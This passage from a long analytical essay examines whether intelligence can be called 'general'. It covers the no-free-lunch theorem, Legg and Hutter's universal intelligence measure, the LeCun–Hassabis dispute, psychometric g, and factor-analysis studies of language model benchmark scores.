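They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure SAI by how fast the system learns new skills. They say SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call SAI general and reject his advice to measure progress against people.

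The emphasis on learning is sensible, because a list of skills can always grow longer. But it is doubtful that SAI passes the three tests any better than rival definitions. A system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would have an enormous range, and most writers would call it general. Half of the definition also relies on a list of tasks that people do, which is the fault SAI's proponents find in other definitions.

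Measuring SAI is also a problem. A tester would have to decide which new skills to try and how much each should count. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility" but leave others to define the term. Speed alone can also mislead, because a system already trained on a supposedly new task would seem to learn it instantly. Chollet's formula corrects for this by accounting for built-in knowledge and experience, but Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of SAI includes no such correction.

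Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, and they have a practical reason for preferring specialists. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and if the number of tasks is infinite, the share for each falls to zero. They cite biologists who found that organisms face similar trade-offs, because a trait that helps in one setting often does harm in another. This is close to Tooby's "iron law", that being intelligent about one thing makes a program stupid about others.

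Dividing the energy this way assumes that each task needs separate effort. A student with 100 hours for ten unrelated subjects has ten hours for each, but if the student spends the first 20 hours learning to read, those hours help with all ten. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. It can also harm performance, an effect known as "negative transfer", when the tasks compete for the same capacity in a network. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, so we cannot conclude from the argument in advance that specialists always perform better.

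They also point to language models that send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. They credit this specialisation for the models' best results. They may be right, but the models still cover a wide range, just as a university with specialised departments still teaches many subjects.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning or search method does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the version that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

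A very small case is enough to show why it is true. Suppose a learner has to work out whether a shop is open on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. There are three inputs, the days, and each has the label yes or no. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions:

| Function | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
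| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

The learner sees the labels for Monday and Tuesday and has to predict the label for Wednesday. Suppose the shop was open on both days. Only functions 1 and 2 fit, and they give different labels for Wednesday. A learner that predicts "yes" is right if the true function is 1, and a learner that predicts "no" is right if it is 2. If the two functions are equally likely, each learner is right half the time.

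The same thing happens whatever the learner saw. Functions 3 and 4 agree on Monday and Tuesday but disagree on Wednesday, as do 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Any learner with a fixed rule predicts Wednesday correctly for exactly one function in each pair, or four out of eight. A learner that tosses a coin also averages one half. With more inputs the table is longer, but the functions that fit the evidence still split evenly on each unseen input.

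It follows that no learner is best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues draw this conclusion from the theorem and use it against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They also restate it as the argument about dividing a finite amount of energy, but that is a separate argument. In the shop example, a learner with unlimited energy and computing power would still average one half, because the two days it has seen contain no information about the third.

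The theorem depends on treating all eight functions as equally likely, so it does not show that people, or machines, must be narrow. For real shops, the functions are not equally likely. If nine in ten of the shops that open on Monday and Tuesday also open on Wednesday, a learner that predicts "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time, and one that predicts "no" only 10 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it averages over many worlds in which the past does not help predict the future.

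If the equal average described our world, nobody could learn to predict anything they had not already seen. Specialists would do no better than generalists, and a protein-folding program would predict the shapes of new proteins no better than chance. Since learning does work, the problems we meet must have some structure that learners can use. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis gives a reason to expect this: most things in nature, from cells to the orbits of planets, have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, which suggests patterns that a neural network could learn.

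The theorem still shows that every successful learner relies on assumptions that suit its problems, as Goldfeder and colleagues also say. But an assumption can suit a very wide range of problems. The assumption that things usually go on as they have been going helps with predictions about shops, weather, illnesses and orbits. How widely a learner can succeed with one set of assumptions depends on how much the world's problems have in common, which the theorem does not establish.

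### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter found a way to average over a vast range of problems without treating them all equally. They wanted a measure that could apply to anything from a fly to a computer program. They describe a problem as an environment that responds to each of an agent's actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar each time it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

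Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses an action after everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which determines how likely each observation and reward is.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
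- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights heavily favour simple environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in a single 20-bit environment and nothing anywhere else scores about 0.00000095. A beginner that earns 0.1 in one 10-bit environment scores about 0.000098, roughly 100 times as much.

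Legg and Hutter defend the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so people score higher if they assume that the world is simple, and under the weighting agents score higher for the same assumption.

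Deep Blue therefore gets a very low score. Its expected reward is high only in chess, which has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. The learner chooses the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. It could never win a serious game of chess, but it outranks Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

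The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, as they replied to Bruce Edmonds, who had argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight without the total becoming infinite. Once the weights differ, some agents can do better than others on average. Legg and Hutter allowed that someone might yet prove a more general theorem that limits computable agents, but they knew of none.

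Chollet's measure also depends on shortest programs, and nobody can compute it exactly either. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, one would try every program in order of length. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will. A short program that is still running after a year may be about to produce the right description or may never stop. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating their score by testing an agent on a large sample of environments and using a different measure of complexity that also counts running time.

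The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in. The rules of chess take many lines in an ordinary programming language. In a language where the single letter "c" stood for all of them, chess would count as a very simple environment and Deep Blue's score would rise. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages, but say that no elegant solution exists.

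The preference for simple environments is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. One worry is that the weights have little to do with what people care about. Any particular environment that needs a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, has a weight of about 1 divided by a number with 302 digits. Running a hospital is far more complex, so being able to do it would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

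Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because finite resources cannot produce strong ability in every computable environment. But the definition is a formula for scoring agents, and an agent can have a score without reaching the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Legg and Hutter chose the word "universal" because human intelligence is "far too limited", but in Legg and Hutter's paper that phrase describes the habit of calling a machine intelligent only when it resembles a person.

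The two papers still agree on the main point more than one might expect. Legg and Hutter describe the human brain as "quite specialised", since much of it processes sensory information. They suggest, without experimental results, that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs. If they are right, people could have wide abilities in the world they live in but score modestly across all computable environments.

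### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025. LeCun said on the podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk then posted "Demis is right". Goldfeder and colleagues later attributed the whole counterargument to both Hassabis and Musk, but Musk's post added no argument.

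Hassabis conceded that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that generality depends on what a system could do in theory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. Hassabis described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and said they can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

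He also used the chess example to support the opposite conclusion. Carlsen plays imperfectly because his memory and his time for each move are limited, but people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny part of all possible problems. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation given enough memory and time, but argue that these limits would apply even if brains were. They also deny confusing the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments with the ability to adapt to any computable task, and argue that people have neither.

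The answer works against the Turing-machine argument, which counts very different systems as equal. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and eventually choose the same move, but if it took thousands of years, nobody would say that the person could play chess at that level. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, even when its only program is a calculator.

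The laptop illustrates another weakness in Hassabis's argument. A system that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. A laptop can run a translation program if someone installs it, but it won't produce one by itself from French novels. Hassabis said that a general system can *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than saying it can compute anything computable. To support it, he would need evidence about how brains learn, not just about their computing power.

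Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with finite brains. LeCun can correctly reply that people invented a game that interested them, but Hassabis only needs inventions such as chess and the 747 to be far removed from hunting and gathering, and they are.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim for human generality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Another kind of being might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for this with computers and written records. He therefore denies that any being could understand something that people never could.

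On this view, Carlsen's weakness at chess hardly matters, because people understood the problem well enough to build machines that explore moves faster than they can. Likewise, people who could not echolocate explained how echolocation works and built sonar. Legg and Hutter use "universal" for a measure of how well an agent performs, whereas Deutsch uses it to describe what an agent can understand.

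Extra speed and memory may not be enough for understanding. Someone could copy out a proof a billion lines long and check each line with a computer's help without understanding why the theorem is true. Deutsch might answer that people would eventually find a shorter and better explanation, but nothing guarantees that a short explanation exists for everything. His claim is also hard to test, because whenever people fail to understand something, he can say that they have not understood it yet.

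### People and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, claims only that people are far more general than chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. He does not think people are perfectly general. We learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, for example, even though calculus is in an objective sense a much easier problem.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea of general intelligence by comparing people with bees and beavers. Bees are born able to build hives, and beavers are born with an instinct for building dams. A person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside to strengthen it. People have also worked out special relativity and built skyscrapers without being born with the ability to do either. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets us learn so many things that evolution did not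 prepare us for, and he leaves open how it works.

The claim is comparative, so arguments about all possible problems do not affect it. Neither people nor chimpanzees can compute more than a tiny fraction of the functions LeCun counted, but people can still learn many more real tasks than chimpanzees can. Yudkowsky also distinguishes having general intelligence from performing at the human level. A machine might learn many different subjects and be worse than people at all of them.

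Someone could object that people chose the tasks for the comparison. Klotz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that we judge the success of species by standards our own intelligence is good at meeting, such as technology and control over the environment, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. Horseshoe crabs do much better by the standard of survival, having existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

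But Klotz is arguing about whether general intelligence is valuable, and he accepts that people have more of it than any other species. Horseshoe crabs have lasted a long time without being able to do many different things. Klotz also gives evidence of human generality that depends less on human tastes. People have settled in deserts, tundra, rainforests and remote islands, all very different from the African savannah where they evolved, while most other species are adapted to particular habitats.

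A stricter test would take its tasks from other animals, such as building a dam, finding water underground or catching fish, and measure which species can learn most of the others' tasks. People would probably do far better than other species if they could use tools. Without tools or anything learned from other people, they would do much worse. No single person could design and build a 747, and much of what looks like the generality of human brains comes from people sharing what they know. This sharing helps explain the difference between people and chimpanzees, but does not make that difference smaller.

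### How much of the dispute is about words

The participants defend different claims about people, and only some of the claims conflict:

| Claim about people | Who defends it | What LeCun and his co-authors think |
|---|---|---|
| They can do well at every computable task | None of these writers | It is false |
| They could learn any computable task with unlimited time, memory and data | Hassabis | It is doubtful, and real people have finite resources |
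| They could understand anything that can be explained | Deutsch | They do not discuss it |
| They can learn a much wider range of tasks than chimpanzees | Yudkowsky | They do not mention chimpanzees, but agree that the human range is wide |

LeCun and Hassabis agree that a finite system must specialise to some extent, and that computers play chess better than people do. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is roughly what Hassabis means when he calls brains extremely general. Whether to call such a range "general" is a question about language. So is whether Carlsen is "good at chess", because the answer depends on whether one compares him with people or with machines.

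Other parts of the dispute are factual. One is whether human learning would be universal with unlimited time and memory, which may be impossible to test. Another is how much worse a system does at each task when it has to cover many, which engineers can test by building specialists and generalists with the same resources. A third is how far people can go beyond the tasks their ancestors faced. Evidence from science and technology suggests they can go a long way, though often slowly and with the help of machines.

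Someone can deny that any intelligence is general without counting every skill as intelligence. *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that LeCun did not consider current language models intelligent, because he thinks real intelligence appears when one solves new problems without prior training. He quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". LeCun therefore accepts something close to the main premise of the argument against narrow intelligence, but also holds that human intelligence is specialised. The two views are consistent if intelligence is the ability to adapt and every mind can adapt only within some range.

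But if no intelligence is general, people and Deep Blue are both specialised, so the word no longer distinguishes them. Deep Blue could play only chess, while Kasparov could have learned a new game within a day. LeCun and his co-authors still need a word for that difference, and they use "adaptable".

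## Whether different abilities go together, in people and in AI models

LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about how many things people can do or learn. In psychology, "general" intelligence instead means a single ability that underlies performance on many tasks, and researchers can look for evidence of one. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and since 2023 several groups have found the same pattern among AI models. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

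### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported these correlations in 1904 and proposed the general factor, *g*, to explain them. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

The average correlation between human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They add that researchers have found a general factor, called *g*, in dogs, orangutans and deer as well as in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that general factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, so the general factor does not depend much on who chose the tests. People's *g* scores also help predict their education, job performance and health.

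To see how psychologists extract such a factor, take four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1. The total variance is then 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Since the tests are all equally related, each gets a weight of ½. The variance of this sum has two parts:

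- Each test contributes ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25, which makes 1 for all four.
- Each pair of tests contributes 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes 1.5 for the six pairs.

The first component therefore has a variance of 2.5, or 62.5 per cent of the total of 4. If the tests were unrelated, the pairs would add nothing and the component would still have a variance of 1, or 25 per cent of the total, so a first component that accounts for only 25 per cent of the variance in four tests is not evidence of a general factor.

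The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. At a correlation of 0.5, four tests give 62.5 per cent and twelve give 54 per cent. Factor analysis, a similar method, counts only the variance that tests share and would give 50 per cent in both cases. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

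In people, the general factor, or *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in mental test scores. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll, who had surveyed many studies of these scores, arranged abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom.

### Why a factor is not yet a mechanism

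Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain, and other researchers linked it to a particular network of brain regions. All of them took *g* to be a cause of test scores, but scores on different tests could be correlated without any such cause.

Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, half of those each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. The first component of four such tests would account for about 62.5 per cent of the variance, as in the example above, even though the mind has no general ability.

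Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, the mutualism model, in which separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In the simplest version, with two abilities, each ability's final level is its own natural limit plus a fraction of the other's final level. If the fraction is ¼ and the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at (2 × ¼) / (1 + (¼)²), or about 0.47.

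On both accounts, *g* summarises the scores without causing them, much as a share index summarises share prices without moving them. Krakauer calls the summary "psychometric *g*" and the supposed cause "psychological *g*". The correlations support psychometric *g*, but they cannot establish psychological *g*, because all these theories predict them.

For people, a general factor means that one number accounts for about half of the differences in test scores. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the name *g* a misnomer because the factor does not mean that people can do everything.

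### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the idea of a single general ability in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. Part of his evidence was that a brain injury can destroy one ability and spare others. He also cited savants, though their skills are only partly independent of IQ.

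People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills and memories. If the intelligences were independent, tests of them should hardly correlate. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory directly in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. They found a strong general factor behind the tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding other people. Tests of music and movement were less closely related to it.

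Gardner objected that such tests draw on language and logic whatever their subject. That may explain some of the correlation, but people who do well on puzzles made only of shapes also tend to have larger vocabularies. The evidence fits Carroll's hierarchy better than a set of independent intelligences, although musical and bodily skills may well depend on separate abilities.

### AI models as test-takers

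To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a mental test. In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one did. The factors represented comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), predicting the next word (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent).

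The analysis fitted the data poorly because it covered so few models, and many of the 29 were different sizes of the same system. But a second statistical method produced a similar division. If the result is right, these models had a few broad abilities that were only moderately related, so "general" is too simple a word for them.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, with 591 models left after they removed near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, more than it usually does in people. They had also expected to find four narrower factors, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

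They did not call this factor "artificial general intelligence", because none of the tests involved spatial ability and the models may have been showing acquired knowledge rather than intelligence. But they cite a proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai that AGI should mean the tendency of a machine's abilities to go together, rather than a human level of ability. On this definition, even a group of very weak models could show AGI. This differs greatly from Gubrud's test, which is whether a machine could replace people.

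The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of evaluating AI, cites the conflict between these two studies as a sign that researchers had not met the conditions for this kind of analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different one.

### Newer studies with more models

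Most of the newer studies also find one dominant factor. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined 4,576 models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely cited benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested models in six areas of creative work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider mix of tests, including coding, mathematics, vision and computer use.

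| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33, 31 and 17 per cent (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 65.6 per cent |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | 75.6 per cent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75 per cent |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative areas | 81.5 per cent |
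| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores, out of 39 | 5 benchmarks, out of 14 | 90 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

Epoch AI's figure may be the most impressive despite looking low, because a first component more easily explains a large share of the variance when there are only five or six tests. However, Epoch AI filled gaps in its data with estimates from models with similar scores, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

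A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that a model's rank on one benchmark is a good guide to its rank on another. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares to IQ.

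A high percentage can also be a sign that the tests overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own result this way and treats it as a reason to develop more distinct tests. Sha and Zhao found that two of the leaderboard's six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

They measure such repetition by "effective dimensionality", the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of all the components. In the example of four tests that correlate at 0.5, the components have variances of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the effective dimensionality is 16 / 7, or about 2.3. Four unrelated tests would have a value of 4. The leaderboard's six tests had a value of only 1.7, so a model that does well on all six has shown less range than if it had done well on six unrelated tests.

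A single general factor does not explain all of a model's performance, either. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. It settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted the models' answers better than a general factor alone. This structure resembles Carroll's hierarchy for people.

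### Did the general factor weaken?

To look for changes over time, Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though 58 per cent of the entries were missing. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component for four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

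| Period | Models with all four scores | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 per cent |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 per cent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 per cent |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64 per cent |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all improved their models by making them larger, so all the scores rose together. Later they specialised, for example by training models to reason at length or to use tools. If so, AI models were becoming less general in Spearman's sense while becoming more capable.

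The fall to 64 per cent is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from only four models, and Krakauer says he could not test it statistically. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period to remove any real relationship between tests, the first component still reached 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. With four models, such a figure would occur by chance more often.

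Krakauer has better evidence of a smaller fall in the first component's share of the variance. When he added a fifth test, on doctoral-level science, the share dropped from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third. In both periods the general factor was stronger than chance would explain. But each figure comes from only seven models, and the average score had risen from 59 to 80 per cent. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together, which can weaken its correlation with other tests even if no model has specialised. When he pooled models from all periods, the first component's share on the original four tests stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

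Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-test scores. The remainders correlated at −0.24 on average, and he concluded that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is nearly what he found.

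Competition mathematics still correlated with science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These correlations suggest narrower abilities below the general one, though 19 models are too few to be confident about them.

### Model size, training data and choice of tests

Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies, because both increase with age. Comparisons of AI models have a similar problem, since newer and larger models tend to do better on everything. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the first component's share on the five tests dropped from 90 to 77 per cent. A substantial general factor remains among models of similar age, but part of the original figure reflects progress over time.

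Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects an AI model's size, which is its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Kearns built a statistical model that treats size separately from ability, and this removed the dominant factor. The statistical model also predicted scores on tests that were not used to fit it better than a rival method.

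Other results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29 per cent (0.54²) of the variance in the factor. However, the relationship was curved, with extra parameters helping most in small models.

If larger models do better across different abilities, size might produce a general ability, or larger models might just have more separate skills. A reader can answer more questions about both history and chemistry with a larger encyclopaedia, even though the encyclopaedia has no general ability.

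Whether two abilities go together can depend on which models a researcher includes. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics test and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at the stories. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size.

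The choice of training material may matter as much. Companies train their models on much of the same text from the internet, and they know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

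Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic concentrated on coding and that the benefits did not fully carry over to mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but the component was only borderline significant, and people can also have particular strengths even though human abilities share a general factor.

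"General" means something different in each of these two worlds. In the deep world, the next improvement to a model should also let it do a new kind of task, with almost no extra work. In the contingent world, a model has wide range only because its developers worked on each part of it, like the phone with a thousand separate programs.

### What correlations can't show about one model

A general factor describes differences within a group, so we can learn little from it about how any one member works. If some of a hundred pocket calculators had more faults than others, the faultier ones would make more mistakes in addition, multiplication and square roots alike. The three scores would correlate strongly and one factor would account for most of the variance, even though every calculator is narrow. Conversely, a hundred identical copies of a very versatile robot would have no general factor,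 because they would not differ.

The studies of AI models also leave out the systems that people usually call narrow. Deep Blue, a chess program, could not attempt any of the leaderboard's tests, so it was not included. The results therefore show only how language models differ from one another.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, describes the comparison with human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive. The same calculation works on both sets of scores even if people and models don't think alike. A person and a model may both be good at arithmetic for entirely different reasons.

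Some researchers would drop the search for an underlying ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a system's average performance over a range of tasks. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains the robot on all three games, and it succeeds. The second prepares it for only two, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind the games, and that robot fails because the games make conflicting demands.

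The example shows that someone can aim for range without assuming a single ability. It leaves open whether such an ability exists, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the games conflict. Unlike average performance, a single ability would give a reason to expect success at a fourth game that nobody had tried.

Researchers could learn more by changing one ability and seeing what happens to the others. Burnell and colleagues came close to this when they compared models that had extra training in following instructions with models that did not. The models with extra training tended to reason better but were worse at predicting the next word. The two groups differed in other ways too, so a proper experiment would give the extra training to some copies of a single model and not to others.

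Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to find an unusual task that no developer has prepared for and check whether performance on it follows the general factor. If it does, the deep world becomes more likely. But people outside the companies do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

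## Breadth as a matter of degree, and systems that fit neither label

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but this does not show whether any of them is narrow or general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think all intelligences are narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two, so "narrow" and "general" name regions of a space with many dimensions. Other researchers have tried to measure breadth, but their results depend heavily on how they count abilities.

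### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. From this definition they argue roughly as follows:

1. A system succeeds or fails at a particular goal in a particular environment.
2. Even a very simple system achieves some goals somewhere, and no finite system achieves every goal everywhere, so generality is a matter of degree.
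3. A system can be good at some goals and bad at others, and there are a great many of them, so generality has many dimensions.
4. There is no definitive list of goals and environments, and no definitive way to decide how much each should count.
5. Therefore any single scale of general intelligence, or any threshold on it, is arbitrary.

Someone could still sort tasks into types, give each type a weight and combine the results into a single score. One such method, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

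Taking people as the standard for general intelligence doesn't seem to settle what counts as general. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling, so one could ask why they are not the standard. People would fail at almost all their goals in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. By a dolphin's standard, people could seem very limited.

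The case against reducing intelligence to a single number is weakest in its evidence about people. A single number loses a lot of information only if abilities vary fairly independently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that human abilities do, but scores on human ability tests correlate at about 0.5. The argument is much stronger for comparisons between different kinds of system, because a correlation between abilities in people gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a dog or a chess program.

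Many comparisons between systems hold even without agreed weights for the tasks. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any weighting. Kasparov is not better than Deep Blue at everything, but Deep Blue would rank higher only if chess carried nearly all the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, writing that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument therefore rules out an exact scale for all systems, but still allows the judgement that one system is much broader than another.

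### How weights change a ranking

When two systems have different strengths, the weight given to each ability can determine which system counts as more general. Suppose system A scores 95, 90 and 10 on three abilities, and system B scores 60 on each. A has the higher average if all three abilities count equally, but B does if the third counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each.

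| How much each ability counts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 65 | 60 |
| A quarter, a quarter and a half | 51 | 60 |

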